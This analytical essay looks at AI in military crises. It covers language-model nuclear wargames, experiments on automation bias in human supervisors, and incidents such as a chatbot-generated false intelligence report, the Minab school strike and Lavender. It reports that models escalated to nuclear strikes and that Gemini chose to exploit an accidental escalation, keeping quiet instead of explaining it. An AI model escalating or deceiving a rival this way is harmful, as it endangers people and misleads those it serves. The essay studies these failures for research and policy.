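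Models reached strategic nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which each side had been warned that the other was about to strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule raised its chosen action to a higher step. In one game it had chosen the final warning, one step below strategic nuclear war. In the other it had chosen a campaign of several tactical strikes (725), which it described as limited to military targets, and the rule moved it up three steps.

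At least one accident occurred in 86 per cent of games, mostly because of how often the designer chose to have accidents happen, as with the Hoover misfire. If a game has about 13 nuclear-level moves and each carries a 10 per cent risk of an accident, the chance of at least one is about 75 per cent.

Extra time after an accident helps only if the side responsible wants to explain it. In the simulated crises, a model could have said publicly that its accidental move was a mistake, but some saw an advantage in keeping quiet. After one accident, Gemini wrote that its rival probably now saw it as more reckless than it was, and that it would use this impression to secure its gains.

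No model made a concession in any game, although eight of the 30 options were concessions. The mildest action any model chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for about 7 per cent of choices. Threats seldom worked, and opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level moves.

### Deadlines and speed

Nine of Payne's games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, though half of those ended well before the deadline. GPT-5.2's median peak escalation level was 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) in the open-ended games and 900 (between the threat against cities and the final warning) in the games with deadlines. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. Claude's median peak was around 850 in both sets.

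GPT-5.2 lost all three of its open-ended games against Claude but won all three of their games with a deadline, so weaker opponents can't explain all of its improvement. They could explain some of it, because GPT-5.2 faced Claude in three of its four open-ended games but in only three of its eight games with a deadline.

A more serious problem is that Payne built the deadlines into the stories, so the two sets of games differed in much more than time. The open-ended games concerned alliances and the rise of new powers. One scenario with a deadline included a warning to each model that the side that hesitated would be annihilated. Another included an instruction to consider "all options" and a threat that the model's government would be overthrown. Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the deadline from the rest of the story. Because each model behaved consistently across scenarios,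 he thinks the deadline mattered most. He also mentions earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 still de-escalated. Those rounds are a better comparison, but they were not among the 21 games.

Even if the games had fully isolated the effect of a deadline, they would not have tested machine speed, because the models did not have to think any faster in the shorter games. The deadline meant that a losing side would run out of chances to recover. GPT-5.2 gave this as its reason in a contest over mineral deposits, writing that "there is no future turn to recover". A government could reach the same conclusion over several months, as German planners did before 1914 when they feared that Russia would soon be too strong to defeat.

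Hardly any game has varied speed alone. RAND's game had fast systems but no slow ones for comparison. CSIS varied what players knew, Hoover varied accuracy and training, and Schneider and colleagues varied cyber weaknesses. A direct test would be simple to design. Organisers could give every team the same crisis and the same automated forces, but vary whether 0, 10 or 300 automated moves pass before players may intervene. If teams that intervened late could usually still stop the fighting, that would weaken the flash war argument.

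### Models, training data or game design

Researchers disagree about why language models escalate in these games. Payne looks for the cause in the models themselves, because different models behaved differently in the same situation. In one alliance crisis, Claude and Gemini escalated to a threat against cities within 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same crisis for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling, though one of them was slowly losing territory. Payne suspects that OpenAI's use of human ratings in training made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, and that an approaching defeat could overcome this reluctance. He says nobody outside the company can prove this.

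Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, writing in War on the Rocks, blame the models' training data. Cold War strategists wrote much more about threats and nuclear strikes than about how to calm a crisis, so a model that imitates them will be better at escalation than de-escalation. They suggest that nuclear strategists may now have a responsibility to write with AI readers in mind. Their explanation does not easily account for the gap between GPT-5.2 and Claude, since OpenAI and Anthropic presumably trained them on much of the same public text.

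League and Dawson suspect that the design of Payne's game shaped its results. They ran a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, and let the models set their own goals and describe their moves freely. The crisis produced nuclear demonstrations but no war. When League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, both sides again backed away, this time without demonstrations. The models used nuclear weapons only when Red was told to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson stress that they ran each version only a few times. They also changed both who set the goals and how the models expressed their moves, so they cannot say which change mattered.

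Payne's scoring rules give their suspicion some support. In each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. A concession would normally have lost territory, so it is less surprising that no model made one. The models were not given the numerical values, but they could see after every turn which side had gained. Scoring cannot be the whole explanation, however, because GPT-5.2 faced the same rules in the open-ended games and kept holding back while losing.

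League and Dawson also observed a result that fits the training-data explanation better than their own. In their Napoleonic wargames, the model playing France invaded Russia in 1812 in every game, regardless of what had happened earlier. It seems to have been reproducing history, and a model might reproduce Cold War strategy in the same way.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), released in August 2026 by researchers from CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, on single multiple-choice questions. Unlike a typical wargame, it had no winner or loser and no opponent who replied. The 76 escalation scenarios offered a choice between no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never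 did. The models chose nuclear threats far more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model.

This result need not contradict Payne's, because the two studies count different things. Payne's figures show whether a model reached a level at any point in a game, and an average game contained about 31 choices. Even a low chance of nuclear use per choice can add up to a high risk over a long crisis. If each choice independently carried a 2 per cent chance, about 47 per cent of games of average length would include nuclear use. Payne's tallies imply that no more than about 11 per cent of all choices were valued at 450 or above.

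Jensen and colleagues did not test deadlines, but they added sentences saying the state's survival was at stake and a strategic nuclear strike was possible. This raised the share of GPT-5.2's answers that included a nuclear threat or nuclear use by 4.2 percentage points. The largest increase was 8.3 points, for the Chinese model DeepSeek, and five of the eight models showed no significant change. Alarming language alone therefore seems too weak to explain GPT-5.2's leap in Payne's games, although its effect might build over many turns against an opponent.

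Which country the models advised mattered more. In otherwise identical scenarios, they chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in an average of 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. They may have learned this difference from their training text. But part of it may be sound reasoning, since real states have different nuclear policies and some answers for China cited its promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

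The answers also varied from run to run. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. With this much variation, some of the differences described in the other two studies could be due to chance, since League and Dawson had only a few runs of each version and Payne usually played each pair of models only once in a given scenario.

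League and Dawson propose settling part of the dispute by running one model a few hundred times in one scenario. The model would be assigned a goal in half the runs and choose its own in the rest. Within each half, it would choose from a menu of moves in some runs and be free to make any move in others. If nuclear use appeared mainly when the model had an assigned goal, earlier studies would have measured the effects of their own rules more than the model's tendencies. Separating the effects of the model from those of its training text would require further tests on several models, ideally ones with known training data.

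AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* raises a different objection, that studies like Payne's imagine an arrangement no government is likely to accept. Payne agrees that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. A model is much more likely to advise an official, who may be in a hurry and ask only once. If the model recommends a nuclear threat, the official will not know that it might have advised restraint a minute later.

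## Experiments on people who supervise fast machines

Psychologists have run many experiments on how people use machine advice when they have only seconds to consider it. A drone operator or a ship's defence crew may have that little time, while an official who asks a language model for advice in a crisis may have minutes.

A human approver is useful only if they reject a larger share of bad recommendations than of good ones. Suppose a targeting program makes 100 recommendations and 10 are wrong. An approver who accepts them all changes nothing. One who rejects a fifth of them at random leaves 80, of which about 8 are wrong, so the error rate is still about 10 per cent. One who rejects 5 of the 10 wrong recommendations and 5 of the 90 right ones cuts the error rate to about 5.6 per cent.

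### How supervision fails

Automation bias can make people follow a machine's wrong advice, or fail to act because it raised no alarm. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured the first kind of error in 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then again two weeks later with an AI program's estimates on screen. The program improved their estimates overall, but they gave up correct estimates for its wrong ones at a rate of about 7 per cent.

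Attention also fades when little happens. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15 per cent of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. People who supervise a reliable machine have just as little to notice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Improving a machine can therefore make its supervisor worse at catching the errors that remain.

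A supervisor who does notice a problem still needs time to take over. In a 2017 driving-simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers took about 2 to 26 seconds to take back control of an automated car when there was no emergency. For a ship's crew facing a missile 90 seconds away, 26 seconds would be more than a quarter of the time available.

### An aircraft-identification test in nine countries

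Many of these experiments involve only a few dozen people, but Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,016 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI program or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and participants could keep or change their own. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was correct. They also described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

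Participants switched in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice varied with participants' background in AI, which the researchers scored from knowledge, familiarity and experience. It was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little about a subject.

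Switching is not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was often right. Participants also found the task very hard. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds with no time limit, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The experiment cannot isolate the effect of a deadline, because the harder rounds also hid more of the aircraft and always came last.

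### Whether more time helps

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) asked 47 people to predict whether students would pass a course, with an AI prediction on screen from the start. They set the time for each decision at 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds. For eight students, they reversed a correct AI prediction. Participants disagreed with these false predictions 48 per cent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67 per cent when they had 25.

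An experiment by Cao and colleagues, described in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), found the opposite. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, and those with more time were more likely to accept its recommendation. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that people in a hurry stick to whichever answer comes first. If so, time pressure will make operators more likely to accept a recommendation when the targeting screen opens with it, and less likely when the screen asks for their view first.

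More time also helps only if people can recognise the error. In Rastogi and colleagues' experiment, the program's predictions for the other 28 students had not been tampered with, but 7 were still wrong. Participants disagreed with the program on only about 10 per cent of those 28 cases, however long they had.

The two studies used ordinary volunteers, and results from more specialised tasks are mixed. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft asked people to accept or reject a program's choice of uncrewed vehicle for a mission. Participants judged the advice less accurately when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25. Among the pathologists, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

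In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy decided whether to launch simulated drone strikes. They had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide, and received AI advice in some rounds. The researchers reported no effect of time or advice on how often participants attacked, but did not report how often they followed bad advice. On a scale from −100 to 100, participants' sense of responsibility averaged 69 with AI advice and 75 without it, and was slightly lower with 4 seconds than with 15.

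Higher stakes may slow people down without making them better at rejecting wrong advice. In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026), 52 people diagnosed an invented bone disease in computer-generated creatures. Those who stood to lose a larger bonus and read that the disease was life-threatening took longer over AI-assisted decisions but relied more on wrong advice. However, participants chose their own pace, so the slow decisions may have been the ones they found hardest.

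It is difficult for a supervisor to learn from a wrong decision when the result comes late. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) describes a naval game in which 26 players divided five aircraft between attack and defence. Every minute, for up to seven minutes, they had 30 seconds to make a decision, with advice from two AI programs. Scores depended mostly on when players sent aircraft to defend their carrier. After a bad game, many left their defence unchanged and delayed their attacks instead, although attack timing affected scores much less.

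Players could see a running score, but it didn't show which earlier decision had caused a loss. No comparison group got quicker feedback, so the delay may not explain the whole mistake. Real commanders may not learn for weeks, or ever, whether they hit the right target.

### The Air Force's DASH trials

The US Air Force's DASH trials (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) have tested AI advice on air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during combat. In the second trial, held in Las Vegas in July 2025, software from six companies and an Air Force team ranked the weapons available for each target. One participant said this task took about 10 minutes without AI.

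Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the work, told DefenseScoop that the software made recommendations 16 times faster and produced 30 times as many options (*AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*). Two companies' programs each generated more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem.

Ohlund said the software's error rates were similar to people's. At the same error rate, producing 30 times as many options means producing about 30 times as many bad ones, although battle managers would mostly look at the top of the list. The Air Force also scored whether options were viable and valid. One company's program produced options that were both about 70 per cent of the time, and Ohlund said that fixing one algorithm would have raised its score above 90 per cent. He did not explain what counted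 as valid. He also did not say how often battle managers caught a bad option, which is the most important figure for supervision.

The scenario was a generic battle between a red and a blue side, and the published results don't mention the enemy using decoys, jamming or false data to mislead the software. Company staff often sat beside the battle managers and improved the software between runs, but a crew in combat is unlikely to have that help. The software also suggested using ships, satellites and cyber weapons that Air Force staff rarely use. One sergeant said he lacked the training to make full use of them, so he would presumably also have struggled to check those suggestions.

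Laboratory tasks differ from war in ways that could make people look better or worse at supervising machines. Volunteers with no military training probably make more mistakes than a practised crew would. But they see many wrong recommendations within an hour or so, which should keep them alert, whereas a crew on night watch might go months without one. Most participants work alone, with no commander pressing them to fire. Their decisions kill nobody, and the researchers know which decisions are correct.

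### One supervisor and 60 recommendations

Speed is a problem even for a supervisor with no biases. Suppose a program sends one person 60 recommendations an hour and a proper check takes two minutes. Even without a break, the supervisor can check only 30 an hour and must either approve the rest unchecked or let them wait.

If 5 per cent of the recommendations are wrong, the supervisor receives an average of three errors an hour, and 1.5 of them go unchecked. The supervisor could instead check every recommendation by spending one minute on each. Suppose a proper check catches 90 per cent of errors and a rushed one catches half. The supervisor would then catch an average of 1.35 errors an hour by checking half the recommendations properly and 1.5 by rushing through them all, so about half the errors would get through either way.

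The DASH figures show that what the supervisor has to check also matters. At twenty problems an hour, the battle manager has three minutes for each, enough to check one chosen option. Checking all 6,000 options at two minutes each would take 200 hours, so the battle manager has to trust the software's ranking.

### Remedies

Some evidence suggests that training helps. Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the nine-country sample. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the comparison group 9 per cent. Only about half of those rounds contained wrong advice, so the estimated rates when the advice was wrong were about 8 and 18 per cent.

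The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice answers right against 52 per cent for the public. Adjusting for this did not remove the gap. But the army selects its cadets, and they took the test three years after the public, so their training may not explain why they did better. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. That figure seems to include people whose first answer was already correct, which makes it a poor measure of distrust.

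In one experiment, people gained no overall benefit from being told how confident a machine was. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave 131 students a program that chose the right vehicle 75 per cent of the time. For about half the students, it also stated whether it was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When its confidence was lower, these students rejected more of its wrong advice but also more of its right advice.

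Showing the program's reasoning improved participants' accuracy and made them faster. In earlier trials, however, it had mainly helped people accept correct advice, and another team found that it made people worse at rejecting wrong advice. Tatasciore and Loft found that it did not cancel out the effect of a shorter deadline.

Asking people to judge first has a similar drawback. According to Mastrianni and colleagues, it can make people less likely to accept AI advice, whether the advice is right or wrong. That may be acceptable before an air strike, where a wrongful attack is irreversible and a missed target may appear again. It is much less acceptable for a crew defending a ship against a missile.

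Designers could go further and withhold recommendations, showing only the relevant information. The evidence for this is weak. Mastrianni and colleagues tested 35 medical providers on simulated emergencies and found that a summary of the patient's condition significantly improved their decisions only when it included a recommendation. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* that people doing an uncrewed-vehicle task decided faster and more accurately with recommendations, and that extra information improved decisions only when recommendations were also given.

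Limiting the rate of recommendations directly reduces the supervisor's workload. A cap of 30 an hour would let the supervisor in the example check every one, if they did not arrive in bursts. None of these experiments tested such a cap, and the delay might be too dangerous for a force under attack.

Rastogi and colleagues propose that people spend more time on a recommendation when the machine is less confident in it. This works only if the machine's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. A decoy good enough to fool the software would probably produce a confident recommendation, so the supervisor would spend little time checking it.

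## Incident records from sea and land operations

Researchers can plant wrong advice in an experiment and count how many people accept it, but outsiders usually learn about a wrong recommendation in real operations only after a disaster or a leak. In September 2026, for example, a leak revealed that a chatbot's mistake had nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

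*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military during the war with Iran that spring. It stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning to intercept the ship.

An analyst at Special Operations Command, which oversees America's commando forces, wrote the report. According to ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the analyst gave intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest to a chatbot, which combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report and circulated it.

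The second use of AI added no information about the ship, but it may have done as much damage as the first because commanders are used to trusting reports in that format. If they had received a pasted chatbot answer, they would at least have seen where the claim came from.

Two of CNN's four sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board the ship, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). Two also said that military aircraft were in the air, according to the CNN passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Just before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the report more closely and discovered that a chatbot had been used and had made a mistake. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that they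 halted the operation before anything happened on the water, and that the ship continued its voyage.

One source said the report "almost started a war", but that is one person's judgement, and a boarding might have led only to a diplomatic protest. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces shadowed it for weeks until the two governments agreed on a search in the Saudi port of Dammam, which found none of the chemicals. The United States refused to apologise and China resented it for years, but the dispute did not lead to fighting.

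The *Yinhe* incident also shows that intelligence can be false without AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, who ran the wargames on cyber weaknesses and nuclear command, is a former Air Force intelligence officer. She told Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, that bad intelligence officers have always passed on claims without explaining how uncertain those claims were. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident in an assessment and harder to see where the data came from.

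### Preparation time or luck

Advocates of physical friction can cite the Chinese ship incident as a success. Boarding teams need transport, weapons and a plan, and aircraft need time to reach their target. The ship was also slow. At 14 knots, a cargo vessel covers only 336 nautical miles in a day, so the Americans could have waited without losing it. Officials used some of this time to check the report. If the chatbot's answer had gone straight to an armed drone already circling the ship, they might have discovered the mistake only after a strike.

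A sceptic would reply that the time nearly ran out. Neither the analyst nor the commanders who started planning around the false claim caught it, and the check came when aircraft were already flying. A rule requiring verification of AI-generated claims should have exposed the error before takeoff, but CNN found no single standard of that kind. Military organisations use different systems and safety procedures. CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before.

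Both readings can be partly right, as an invented example shows. Suppose officials have a 5 per cent chance of spotting the error in each hour of preparation. They will probably miss it if they have one hour, but have a 71 per cent chance of finding it if they have 24. The boarding would still go ahead in the remaining 29 per cent of cases. A mandatory one-hour check that catches 90 per cent of such errors would do better than 24 hours of preparation without one.

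Which reading is right depends on what prompted the check. A routine review before the mission would suggest that the system worked, though late, while an officer happening to find the report odd would suggest that the error was caught by luck. Keating notes that CNN did not report how the error came to light.

CNN also could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The public accounts do not name the ship or give the number of hours between the report and the check. They also mention no contact with Beijing. In the *Yinhe* case, such contact gave China a chance to deny the accusation and agree to a search. CNN received no response from the Pentagon or from Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii-based command whose intelligence the analyst had used.

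Before the story broke, Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of Special Operations Command, told a conference that US troops "have to be very careful" about how they bring AI into lethal operations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Head of US Special Operations Command wary of AI use in military* (2026). The false report did not involve a weapon, so a rule covering only weapons would not have applied to it.

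### A thousand targets in a day

By the time the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American ships, aircraft and missiles were already within range. Physical friction would not delay them much until they needed supplies or had to move. Leaders had weeks to reconsider while the fleet gathered, but very little time after the launch. A warship sailing at 15 knots takes about two weeks to cover 5,000 nautical miles, while a cruise missile flying at 880 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 kilometres in 34 minutes.

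The target lists were ready too. Keating cites a Bloomberg report that US forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day, in a coordinated barrage that the Maven Smart System made possible. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports instead that AI suggested about 1,000 targets that day. Both could be true, but planners may have rejected some suggestions and struck other targets from older lists. The Decoder also cites a Wall Street Journal count of more than 3,000 targets hit in the first days of the war.

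Maven grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme of the 2010s that used software to help analysts search huge quantities of drone video. According to Defense One (2026), Google withdrew from it in 2018 after employees objected, and the data company Palantir took over. The present system combines Anthropic's language model, Claude, with maps, databases and older kinds of software, so it is hard to say what "AI" did in any particular strike.

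Reviewers could have had enough time to check every target even when a thousand strikes took place in one day. If each target needed a two-hour review, the whole list would take 2,000 hours, or one 40-hour week for 50 analysts. An air force planning a campaign for weeks could finish those reviews before the first launch. It would struggle to do the same for new targets that appeared once the war had begun, such as mobile missile launchers, which might move within the hour.

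Small error rates matter more when a list contains many targets. One that was 99.9 per cent accurate would still contain, on average, one wrong target in every thousand.

### The school in Minab

Shajareh Tayyebeh, a girls' elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, was among the places hit on the first day. In a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), 25 senators cite reports that at least 175 people were killed, about 120 of them children. Keating puts the toll at more than 150, while PressTV's *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster, gives 168. 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026) calls the strike the deadliest reported of the war.

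The mistake behind it was years old. The US military had listed the site as a naval facility. In 2019, according to press reports that the senators cite, an analyst noted that it seemed to have become a school. But the analyst entered the note in an intelligence tool that was not connected to the authoritative target database. Reviewers looked at the site several more times, but nobody updated the database. The senators also mention allegations that staff ignored the system's warnings about outdated intelligence for "expediency".

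The Decoder, which draws mainly on a Los Angeles Times investigation, explains how this could happen. The central database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Target vetting, which tests the intelligence behind each target, is optional. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether the review included vetting. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

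AI's role in the strike is disputed. In June, AP's *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds* (2026) reported that officials had preliminarily accepted American responsibility, and it gave outdated intelligence as the cause. The 25 senators' July letter describes failures by people and databases and does not mention AI. Two months later, Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons wrote another letter citing public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material they released does not independently establish that the platform did so.

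The old database entry is enough to explain why the military thought the school was a naval site. Maven may have ranked the target, matched it to a weapon or simply passed it along. If so, AI's main contribution was probably speed, which made it less likely that anyone would recheck the entry. Planners may instead have chosen the building long before, and AI may have made no difference. The Pentagon's own investigation might settle the matter. Investigators reportedly submitted it in April, but Congress had not received it by mid-July. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a further CNN report that the military had put off a separate review of the intelligence.

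Minab does not fit well with the view that delay makes operations safer. The analyst noticed the change, understood it and wrote a note about it more than six years before the missile strike. Noticing and understanding a problem are usually the hardest steps in stopping a mistake, but the warning did not reach the people who could act on it, so more years of delay would not have helped.

Palantir has since upgraded Maven, and Bloomberg reports that the changes are meant to make the system review its underlying intelligence again before it recommends a target. The check rightly comes before anyone launches a weapon, but its value depends on what data the software can access. If the 2019 note stays in an unconnected tool, reviewing the same database again will produce the same answer. Some targeting experts would also have the system automatically check targets against public services such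 as Google Maps, which might have flagged a school.

Another warning would also achieve little if staff did ignore the earlier ones. A stricter rule would block strikes on any target whose imagery was more than, say, two years old until a person had examined a recent picture. Commanders would probably resist this rule because it could block strikes on a large part of their target list. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

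### Lavender in Gaza

In Gaza, the Israeli army had fresh information on its targets, but its officers may have spent very little time checking it. The Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported in April 2024 on Lavender, a program that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Officers set a threshold, and the program marked everyone above it as a possible target. Lowering the threshold added possible targets without any new intelligence.

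Six Israeli intelligence officers told the reporters that early in the war Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, and that internal checks had found it wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. At that rate, about 3,700 of them would have been marked in error, though the army did not attack everyone on the list. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. Keating cites +972 Magazine's finding that personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's decisions.

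The army rejected this account. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and that its systems were only tools for analysts. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful.

The two sides could partly be describing the same procedure, since a rule may require an independent examination that officers complete in 20 seconds. Outsiders cannot tell how common such short approvals were, because the reporting depends on six people who had reasons to speak out and the army has not published records of how long its officers took.

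If the officers' account is accurate, no physical deadline forced them to hurry, unlike a crew that may have 90 seconds to defend its ship from an incoming missile. The men on Lavender's list were often at home with their families, and according to the same reporting, another program alerted the army when they got there. Checking all 37,000 names for half an hour each would have taken 18,500 hours, or about nine working weeks for 50 analysts. The war lasted far longer than that, so the 20-second checks resulted from the army's decisions about staffing and pace.

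A longer review would have helped only if it brought in new information. An officer who checks that a target is male will notice when the program has mistakenly marked a woman, but will miss a man marked because he inherited a militant's phone or shares a militant's name. In the Minab case, too, a reviewer who consulted only the target database would have seen the site listed as a naval facility.

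### Ground friction in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine have sent millions of drones into battle, yet Russia captured less than 1 per cent of Ukraine's territory in 2025. The drones' speed has not led to rapid advances, partly because so many fail to reach their targets. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, of the British defence institute RUSI, estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to do so. A pilot steers these small aircraft through a live video link, and jamming the link is one of the main ways to stop them.

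The two armies counter jamming in two ways, which have opposite effects on human control. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, often 10 to 20 kilometres long, that carries the pilot's commands and is immune to radio jamming. The cable is heavy and catches on trees, but the pilot steers until impact. Other drones carry software that takes over when the link fails. Usually the pilot selects a target and the drone flies the last few hundred metres by itself.

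Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, reported in March 2025 that autonomous guidance had raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. She also found that people still chose the targets and that fully autonomous weapons were not yet in regular use. Autonomy has probably spread since, because the incentive is strong. Jamming is a kind of friction that designers can avoid by removing the human operator, so it may slow attacks now but lead to weaker human oversight of later ones.

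Software cannot remove the other obstacles so easily. A small attack drone usually flies for less than half an hour, and cold weather drains its battery sooner. Rain and fog can ground it. Soldiers also have to bring drones, batteries and explosives to the front along roads that enemy drones are watching.

Ground robots have a harder time than aircraft because they must cross mud, craters and rubble, and can lose their radio link behind a hill. Both armies use them mainly to carry supplies and bring back the wounded, but some carry weapons. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi using only remotely operated robots and drones. Ukraine's Third Army Corps later said that a robot armed with a machine gun had held a position for 45 days, although it needed servicing and ammunition about every two days.

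These obstacles offer little protection against weapons that are already close to their targets. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service launched 117 drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases and attacked bombers of types that can carry nuclear weapons. The operation had taken about 18 months to prepare, but the final flights took minutes, even though one of the bases was more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while US officials estimated that it had hit about 20 and destroyed about half of those.

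Russia could have discovered the plot at any point in those 18 months, but once the drones took off, it had almost no time to react. It responded with conventional attacks on Ukrainian cities. The players in the CSIS wargame faced a similar problem when conventional weapons hit their satellites and warning radars, because damage to nuclear forces can look like the start of a worse attack.

### Uncrewed vessels

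Navies may soon be able to leave cheap weapons close to a rival in much the same way. Ukraine's Magura V5, an uncrewed boat that sank several Russian ships in 2024, has a range of about 800 kilometres and cruises at about 22 knots. It needs almost 20 hours to travel that far from its home coast, more than enough time for a two-hour review. But a similar boat waiting 10 nautical miles from a fleet could reach it in 15 minutes at 40 knots.

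Crewed warships can also wait near a rival, but their sailors need food, rest and a journey home. A navy could keep dozens of small uncrewed boats near a strait for much longer, until they ran low on fuel or were damaged by salt or a storm. Samuel Paparo, the admiral commanding US forces in the Pacific, said in 2024 that he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" if China invaded. He hoped this would hold China back for a month while other forces got ready. The plan relies on machines already nearby because everything else takes so long to arrive.

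Losing a remote link can still stop an attack. In September 2022, Ukrainian drone boats heading for the Russian fleet at Sevastopol lost contact and washed ashore because Elon Musk's Starlink satellite service did not cover the waters near Crimea. Musk had refused a request to extend coverage, saying he feared a major escalation. Navies have good reason to build boats that can finish an attack without a link, because a company or an enemy jammer could otherwise stop it.

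Faults become more serious when such boats operate close to a rival. AI Incident Database (2026) records an accident in June 2025 in which a US Navy uncrewed vessel threw the captain of a support boat into the water. The captain declined medical attention. The entry attributes the accident to human error and software failures, including poor communication between the vessel's own systems and separate autonomy software. The crew of a Chinese patrol ship could have mistaken the same fault for an attack if it had happened beside them.

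Governments may also be less eager to retaliate when they lose uncrewed vessels or aircraft. In 2016 China seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea and gave it back five days later. After Iran shot down a US surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump said he had cancelled a strike ten minutes before it was due because killing 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg found that wargame players retaliated less after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft.

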